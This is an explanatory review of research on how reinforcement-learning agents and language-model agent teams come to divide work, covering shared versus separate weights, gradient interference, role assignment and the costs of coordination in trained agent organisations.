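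In Cleanup, seven agents share an orchard and a river. Apples grow back only while the river is fairly clean, and the team's reward is the number of apples eaten, so somebody has to clean without eating. With private adapters, three agents became eaters, three became cleaners that ate nothing, and one barely moved. Nobody had assigned these roles. With a single shared adapter, the agents all behaved much alike and the team collected almost nothing. The averages over 20 test episodes were:

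| Game | Private adapters | One shared adapter | Menu without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup (apples) | 93.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Overcooked (soups) | 6.8 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Commons Harvest (apples) | 95.7 | 90.4 | 76.6 |

The shared adapter did nearly as well in Commons Harvest, where all agents can do the same work as long as they don't strip the trees.

In Cleanup, the prompts that Mao and Perrault print include each agent's number and position, so identical inputs can't explain the collapse. In some training rounds, the team with the shared adapter collected about 55 apples before falling back, which presumably required some agents to clean while others ate. The shared adapter could apparently support both jobs for a while, but training didn't stabilise this division of labour.

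Mao and Perrault compared the adapters using a single training seed and did not tune the settings separately for each design. A shared adapter also has only a seventh as many trainable weights as seven private ones. They checked the role assignment on only one seed too. The three eaters' counts there were 57 to 60 apples each, or about 175 in total. That is nearly twice the team's average, so those counts can't describe a typical episode. The drop from 93 apples to almost none is large enough to take seriously, but the experiment needs repeating.

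Giving each agent its own adapter was not enough to produce roles either. When agents had to write out their actions instead of choosing from the menu, all seven ate apples, and the agent that ate the most changed from episode to episode. How agents specified their actions therefore influenced whether roles formed.

The task also mattered. On an Overcooked layout where each cook could make soup alone, the same training produced no handovers. One agent chose to load onions about 69% of the time and also did the later steps, while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence would be high if waiting counted as a task, although they had hardly divided the cooking. Mao and Perrault call them a worker and an idler. That may be too harsh. The agents delivered four and two soups when each worked alone but about seven together, so the second agent probably contributed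 something. On another layout, where neither cook could reach everything, trained pairs delivered 7.6 soups on average, and each agent delivered none alone.

### Do the agents' updates conflict?

Mao and Perrault blame the shared adapter's failure on conflicting updates but did not measure them. Tessera and colleagues measured them in the Specialisation Game, where agents get higher rewards by choosing different actions. In a shared network that received both IDs and observations, the agents' updates conflicted, with negative cosine similarities. When the network received only the IDs, the similarities were close to zero and the agents did better. HyperMARL reduced the conflict while still using the observations.

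This fits the interference hypothesis, but the HyperMARL paper reports these similarities only for that one small game. For Dispersion, it reports that updates were less noisy under HyperMARL, which is a different finding. Performance fell in both Dispersion and the humanoid task when the hypernetwork received the observations along with the embedding. That supports keeping the two inputs separate, but it doesn't show directly that conflicting updates caused the drop.

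Conflict between two agents also only slows their learning, as in the earlier example. If they call for equally large updates $g_1$ and $g_2$, the effect of the combined update on the first agent is proportional to

$$g_1\cdot(g_1+g_2) = \lVert g_1\rVert^2\,(1+\cos\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the updates. This is never negative.

*Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung, 2026) applies a stricter test, but to a single controller rather than a team dividing its work. The controller faces a sequence of phases with different demands and always knows which phase it is in. It can use one policy for all phases or a separate policy for each. In the main example, it positions two high-altitude communication platforms as the areas with the most users change. With 20 phases of 500 steps each and five million steps of training,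 separate policies earned a reward of 43.3 per step, compared with 26.2 for the shared policy.

Interference didn't explain this gap. Loussouarn and colleagues compared each phase's own update with the average update the shared policy received, and found that the average worked against at most 2% of phases. Updates from about half of the pairs of phases had negative similarities, but the positive similarities offset them. In a separate comparison, methods designed to remove conflicts between updates raised the shared policy's reward only from 25.5 to 28.9.

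Loussouarn and colleagues propose gradient dilution instead. If $M$ phases call for equally large but unrelated changes, the similarity between each phase's update and the average is

$$\cos(g_m,\bar g) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

The predicted value is 0.71 for two phases and 0.22 for twenty, and the measured values were 0.68 and 0.20. The shared update is spread over many directions, so any one phase gets only a small part of it.

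Dilution describes the updates well but is less convincing as the cause of the gap. A shared policy for 20 phases takes about a twentieth of a full step for each phase at every update. Twenty separate policies that split the same experience each get a twentieth as many updates, so both should progress at roughly the same rate. Longer training should also make up for dilution, yet the shared policy still earned only 30.1 after four times as much training. Wider or deeper networks didn't close the gap. Loussouarn and colleagues also point to the difficulty of fitting many behaviours with one finite network, which remains a possible explanation but is hard to test separately.

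It is uncertain how far this carries over to teams. Teammates learn at the same time, and each changes the conditions the others learn under, whereas a schedule of phases is fixed. Separate policies for phases also have a weakness that teammates with a common reward need not have, because each policy trains only on its own phase. In one test, taking the larger immediate reward trapped the controller in the next phase. The shared policy gave up that reward in 96% of episodes, but the separate policies did so in only 10%.

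The measurements also come from policies that had already been trained. Conflict could still matter early in training, when agents that start out alike begin to differ. Researchers could apply the same test to Dispersion or Cleanup by counting how many agents the combined update makes worse, starting from the first updates.

### What separate weights add

The Specialisation Game gives the best indication of what separate weights do for identical agents. In its repeated version, every agent sees what the whole team did in the previous round. The table compares the average rewards that Tessera and colleagues report with what agents would earn by choosing at random:

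| Agents | One network | One network with IDs | Separate networks | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Agents that shared one network and had no IDs earned the same reward as they would if they all chose the same action. Agents with separate networks did much better, but with 16 agents they did no better than random choice, so they had hardly learned to coordinate. Separate weights let them keep whatever different preferences they happened to have, and that alone gave them ten times the reward of a team in which every agent did the same thing.

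Agents sharing one network could learn different roles from their IDs when no other input mattered. In the one-shot version of the game, where agents have no previous round to observe, one network with IDs stayed close to the best possible reward with up to 32 agents. Adding observations made the same roles harder to learn.

Separate networks are a disadvantage when agents should act alike. In a companion game that rewards identical actions, 16 agents with separate networks scored 0.07, while agents sharing one network scored 1.00. In the phase experiments, when a controller had to hold a pendulum at the same angle in all ten phases, ten separate policies did far worse than one shared policy and caught up only with four times as much training data.

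Agents with identical weights can take different roles if their positions, instructions or histories differ, as in some organisations of language-model agents. Once agents have different inputs and the task rewards different roles, separate weights mainly help with training. They seem most useful when rewards are rare, there are many roles, or agents observe much the same thing but should respond differently.

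If a design doesn't fix how much agents share, the amount of sharing can also adapt to the task. Tessera and colleagues measured the average cosine distance between the embeddings of four HyperMARL agents trained in Navigation. The distance fell from 1 to 0.88 when all four agents had the same goal, but stayed at about 1.01 when their goals differed.

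## Do language-model agents divide work without assigned roles?

A language-model agent reads text, decides what to do next and acts through tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Designers who put several agents on one project usually assign each a role, such as planner or reviewer. The agents are often copies of one model. Copies have identical weights, so they can differ only through their context, the text each has received and written so far.

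Most studies keep the weights fixed, so agents can adapt only through their context and lose whatever they learned when that context is cleared. Other studies train the weights. The studies also differ in how much the designers decide in advance, from a bare group chat to a firm with a chief executive.

### A group chat without jobs

In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put seven different language models into a group chat and gave them a project to discuss, such as a food-delivery app with a budget of €50,000. The prompt gave each agent only its own nickname and those of the others. Two other models labelled the messages for behaviours such as leading, agreeing and going into technical detail. El Kandoussi then compared the agents' behaviour profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two agents show these behaviours in the same proportions.

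The average similarity was 0.56 in the mixed groups and 0.85 in groups of eight copies of one model. The mixed groups became just as uniform (0.89) when their prompt was empty. Agents that started out alike mostly stayed alike in this study. Chance probably explains part of the remaining difference between the copies, since each agent sent only about eleven messages in a conversation.

Even the mixed groups did not show division of labour in the sense used here. An agent that leads the discussion and one that supplies technical detail may both be working on the same plan, and El Kandoussi did not measure what the groups achieved. Agents came closest to dividing tasks when an eighth model crashed, as it did every time. In 21 conversations, other agents took over its work twice and shared it out three times.

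A harder task can produce more structure. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) describes a test from Anthropic's documentation of its model Claude Opus 5.5, in which a hundred agents had only messaging tools. When the agents translated mathematics into the formal language Lean, a dozen became sub-leaders between the lead agent and the rest. The same model formed no such layer on a knowledge-base task, so the difference seems to have come from the task.

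### New roles for every task

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, ran about 25,000 tasks with groups of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were invented office work, such as reviewing the security of a program or planning a migration. In a pilot with eight agents, the main difference between conditions was how agents came by their roles:

| How agents got their roles | Quality of the result (0.25 to 1) |
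|---|---|
| One agent assigned them | 0.64 |
| Agents chose in turn, seeing the finished work of those before them | 0.72 |
| Agents announced their intentions, then all decided at once | 0.51 |
| All decided at once, knowing only the roles from earlier tasks | 0.50 |

Agents that chose roles at the same time often picked the same one. Those that chose in turn could see what was missing. Choosing in turn also solves the XOR game for agents with a shared policy. But later agents can also correct and extend what the others have written, so better-chosen roles may explain only part of the higher score. Another language model graded the quality, and Dochkina has not yet checked its grades against human judgement.

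The eight agents never settled into stable roles. They used 5,006 different role names during the experiment, and an index of role stability was close to zero. The number of names overstates the variety of roles, because a "security analyst" and a "security reviewer" may do the same job. Still, if agents take up a new role with each task, their division of labour is at most spontaneous and does not last.

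Dochkina argues that a language model can switch from architect to analyst without any loss, and that fixed roles therefore copy a human limitation. This is plausible when each task starts afresh, though the experiment did not measure losses from switching. But in a long project, if an agent has spent three hours reading a program, its replacement would have to repeat some of that reading.

In a different set of experiments, the system recorded each agent's skills and assigned parts of the task by competence. Role stability was 0.75 with four agents and 0.91 with 64. A record of past work can evidently keep an agent in the same job, which is consistent with both Smith's account and the ant model of Theraulaz and colleagues. But the agents did not find these jobs themselves, because the system matched them to the work.

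Freedom to choose raised the quality score of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.574 to 0.594 but lowered that of GLM-5 from 0.574 to 0.519.

### A village with settled habits

In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the division of labour did settle in a simulated village of 18 agents, all copies of one model. Twelve belong to two families of six, and the others have no relatives. In each of 30 rounds, the agents form communities, make speeches and propose how to divide the labour. Each agent then chooses how to split its own labour among three resources, and the community pools the goods and shares them out. The designers supply no manager or vote, but they do supply the families, the rounds of proposals and a sequence of prompts that takes each agent through an emotional reaction, a moral judgement and an update of its relationships.

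Ji and colleagues use a lock-in score to measure how firmly the division of labour has settled. The score levelled off at 0.972 when all agents had equal skills. When different groups were good at different things, it levelled off somewhat sooner, at 0.985. Differences in skill therefore seem to have had little effect on whether the division of labour settled.

A division of labour requires agents to settle on different resources, as well as to be stable. If all eighteen agents in the village gave a third of their labour to each resource every round, they would be stable, but they would all be generalists. Normalised mutual entropy between agents and resources would directly measure whether they settled on different resources.

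If the agents did divide the work, it is unclear what they gained, since equally skilled agents gain nothing by specialising if output is proportional to labour, as in the two-good model. Habit is a more likely cause, because each agent sees what the others propose and carries its relationships from one round to the next. Family membership also made the agents less alike than their skills suggest. With equal skills, 34% of proposals stayed within a family and only 7% passed between the two families. Running the village without families, or without public proposals, would show which of these sustains the pattern.

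### Taking the roles away

Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, removed the assigned roles from a team of agents. Three copies of one model worked on competition mathematics in a fixed order. With roles, the first planned, the second solved the problem and the third reviewed the answer. Without roles, all three got the same prompt, which told them to continue the work and give their current best answer.

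Without assigned roles, the agents mostly stopped dividing the work. For each of the three models tested, the share of first rounds in which all three agents gave a full answer rose from at most 12% with roles to at least 85% without them. Most of this increase came from the planner, whose instructions had forbidden it to state an answer. Some must also come from the new prompt, which asked every agent for an answer.

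Duplicating work did not make a team's first answer less accurate. Accuracy was the same with and without roles for two models, and five percentage points higher without them for the third. This makes sense if one agent can solve the whole problem, because a separate planner then adds nothing. The agents had access to their position in the line and to what came before, which gave them a cue for taking different parts, but they had no reason to do so.

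Roles did matter after a wrong first answer. An evaluator that knew the solution returned a verdict and a hint, but only if the third agent had approved the answer for submission, and reviewers often withheld approval. With the model gemma-4, teams with roles submitted 1.3 answers per failed problem and recovered from 22% of their failures, while teams without roles submitted 3.2 and recovered from 61%. Yang and colleagues then kept the role prompts but submitted an answer after every round, and recovery rose from 20% to 61% on a subset of 400 problems. This single exploratory run suggests that the reviewer's veto, rather than the division of work, had lowered recovery.

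Giving an agent a role label without a matching tool or duty seems to have little effect. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), the model GPT-4o-mini performed no better with professional titles than with no role.

### Learning a role in words

Agents can also learn their instructions. In *LangMARL* (2026), two agents start in the same position as general problem solvers. A central evaluator describes in words how each contributed to the result, and the method uses this feedback to rewrite each agent's instructions. In a coding example, one agent came to write the program while the other criticised and refined it, although no prompt had specified these roles. Such roles are emergent only if the evaluator reports whose work helped without advising an agent to take a particular role, such as critic.

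*ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) extracts roles from records of teams at work by looking for behaviour that predicts later success, then turns them into readable instructions. On two question-answering benchmarks, agents with these roles did better than agents with no roles, handwritten roles or random roles. Together with the mathematics study, this suggests that roles help when they capture a difference that has already proved useful. However, the roles are learned and then assigned to the agents, rather than chosen by them.

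### An organisation trained on one reward

Zarov and colleagues trained a language model, Avalon-M1-Mini, to work as a whole organisation. A chief agent, called the CEO, reads the task, decides which specialists to hire and writes a role description for each. It can have up to eight specialists at a time. The agents share files and a message board, and each can read everything the others have read or written. All of them, including the CEO, run on the same weights.

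Reinforcement learning adjusts those weights to raise a single reward for the organisation. Everything the agents wrote gets the same credit, whether or not it helped. Two other features push the agents towards teamwork. An organisation loses reward if it hires fewer specialists than its budget allows. It also has to work within a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. Without the limit, one agent that took eight times as long would earn the same reward as eight working in parallel. The model trained for 200 steps on tasks from 147 environments, including software projects, betting markets and scientific research.

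Over training, the chief changed whom it hired. The table gives the change in each kind of role's share of all hires, in percentage points:

| Training environments | Became rarer | Became more common |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Building (−25.8) | Verification (+13.5), lead (+11.5) |
| Deep research | Research (−10.9) | Verification (+6.4) |
| Business simulations | Building (−4.2), execution (−2.3) | Risk (+5.8) |

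Lead engineers made up about 1% of hires in large software projects for the first 80 steps and 11% by the end. The share of the chief's opening plans that gave each agent a different component to build fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with one main builder and others to test and review rose from 22% to 49%. The shift was smaller but in the same direction on software benchmarks outside the training set, where building roles fell by 7.7 points, leads rose by 4.8 and verification rose by 5.1.

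The leads differed from their colleagues in behaviour as well as title, which matters because an agent may not do the work its title describes. They took twice as many production steps, such as editing code, and spent 6.5% of their steps on coordination, compared with 31% for other specialists. Those specialists read the lead's work 15 times as often as that of any other colleague. The lead was thus the main builder, whose work the others tested and extended, rather than a manager who mostly passed on reports.

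Within one project, this meets the definition of division of labour, because specialists normally stay until the end and do different things. The division does not last beyond the project, and the same model weights are used for other roles in the next task.

### The time that coordination takes

Zarov and colleagues measured how much of their working time agents spent on messages, hiring, shared documents and other dealings with the organisation. The share was 12% with a budget of one specialist, 27% with four and 30% with eight. All three figures come from the last 50 training steps, so the increase is across organisation sizes, not over the course of training.

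Two simple models bracket what one might expect. Suppose that each link between two agents takes a fraction $c$ of the time of both. If everyone talks to everyone, each of $n$ agents has $n-1$ links. In a tree, where everyone but the chief has one superior, there are only $n-1$ links in total, which is $2(n-1)/n$ per agent. The shares of time spent on coordination are therefore

$$u_{\text{connected}} = c\,(n-1), \qquad u_{\text{tree}} = \frac{2c\,(n-1)}{n}.$$

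The best fit has $c = 0.048$ for the connected model and $c = 0.162$ for the tree:

| Agents, including the chief | Measured share | Tree | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 16% | 5% |
| 8 | 30% | 28% | 34% |
| 9 | 29% | 29% | 38% |

The tree model fits well ($R^2 = 0.88$), while the connected model fits worse than a flat line. If the pattern continued, coordination would never take more than 32% of the time in a tree, whereas a fully connected organisation of about 22 agents would spend all its time coordinating. Becker and Murphy's limit on specialisation requires each member's coordination burden to keep rising with team size. There is little sign of this in these organisations, though nine agents are too few to settle the matter.

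A good fit to the tree's curve doesn't mean that agents communicate along a tree. Specialists spent at most about 3% of their working time dealing with the chief, whatever the size of the team. Their contact with one another grew, taking about 12% of their time in the larger teams by the end of training. Zarov and colleagues point out that the comparison also depends on counting work on shared documents as coordination. And the chief decides how many agents to hire, so harder tasks may lead to both larger teams and more talk.

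Teams of five to eight specialists scored best when they spent 15% to 20% of their time on coordination. Teams with a budget of eight spent well above that on average. They may have been talking more than was useful, or difficult projects may have needed more discussion and still scored worse.

Output, measured in lines of code, grew more slowly than the number of specialists, $N$. It rose as $N^{0.66}$ on open-ended tasks, where many strategies can work, and as $N^{0.31}$ on tasks with a fixed answer or specification. Eight specialists would thus write 3.9 times as much code as one on the first kind of task and 1.9 times as much on the second. This fits the view that task structure limits what extra agents can add.

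Zarov and colleagues caution against overinterpreting the exponents, because $N$ doesn't count the chief. If output were proportional to the whole organisation, $N+1$, their method would give an exponent of about 0.73 over this range. The open-ended exponent is therefore not far from what proportional growth would give. Lines of code also measure volume, and a larger team may write more than the job requires.

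### What the organisation gains

Eight extra agents also produce more text, and a language model often does better when it can write and think for longer. Zarov and colleagues therefore compared the organisation with a single agent that had to keep working until it had produced as much output. They also ran eight agents that never communicated, after which the same model picked the best of their answers. The scores, in percent, include:

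| Benchmark | One agent | Organisation with up to eight hires | One agent, same output | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| DRACO (research reports) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| IMO-ProofBench (proofs) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Terminal-Bench (coding) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
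| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 27.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |

Where the organisation beat the ordinary single agent, a single agent with the same output as the organisation recovered about four fifths of the gain. The eight separate agents scored within a point of the organisation on average. Most of the improvement comes from doing more work, and dividing that work adds little to the score. The organisation did best against the separate agents on professional tasks and research reports, which require combining different pieces. The separate agents did better at finding facts, where only one of the eight needs to find the answer.

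Division of labour saved time. The single agent with the same output took about three times as long as the organisation, and the separate agents took nearly twice as long. These times are calculated from the length of the longest chain of dependent work, so they leave out delays on busy computers.

The organisation brought no consistent gain on coding benchmarks, although its roles had changed most in software. The drops were small in absolute terms. On SWE-Bench Pro, one agent solved 14 of 51 problems, an organisation with two hires solved 18 and one with eight solved 12. Scores were almost equal on a third coding benchmark, ProgramBench. Zarov and colleagues cite Anthropic's researchers, who consider most coding a poor fit for teams of agents because its parts depend too much on one another. This could be described as low parallelizability, but here dividing the work on a shared program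 hurts agents' results, as does duplicating it.

### Are the chief's roles emergent?

In any single project, the chief assigns the roles by naming them and writing their descriptions. But the chief learned to hire lead engineers and more verifiers through training on the organisation's reward, without a designer telling it to, so its habit of assigning these roles is emergent. Zarov and colleagues compare the shared weights to a gene pool in which successful roles spread. The evolved robots of Ferrante and colleagues also shared one set of rules, but each robot found its own job on the slope.

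The chief's descriptions function like an agent ID, which may be why these agents did not need separate weights. In contrast, Mao and Perrault's agents needed private adapters to divide the work in Cleanup.

Much of the structure was in place before the reward had any effect. The designers created the role of chief and penalised the chief for leaving jobs unfilled. The model had also learned from human writing, which is full of lead engineers and code reviews, and from 38,374 examples produced by another language model. Zarov and colleagues accept that these influences may drive many of their findings. Imitation may well explain why the chief tried lead engineers at all, but it does not by itself explain why lead roles stayed rare for 80 steps and then multiplied. It is also unclear whether the new roles raised the scores, since everything else about the model was changing too.

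Zarov and colleagues mention a possible alternative design in which all the agents have the same tools, reward and time limit, and there is no leader. This would be a better test of emergence because, if some agents became builders and others checkers, nobody would have assigned those jobs. An experimenter could then give every agent the same instructions halfway through a project and see whether each kept its job.
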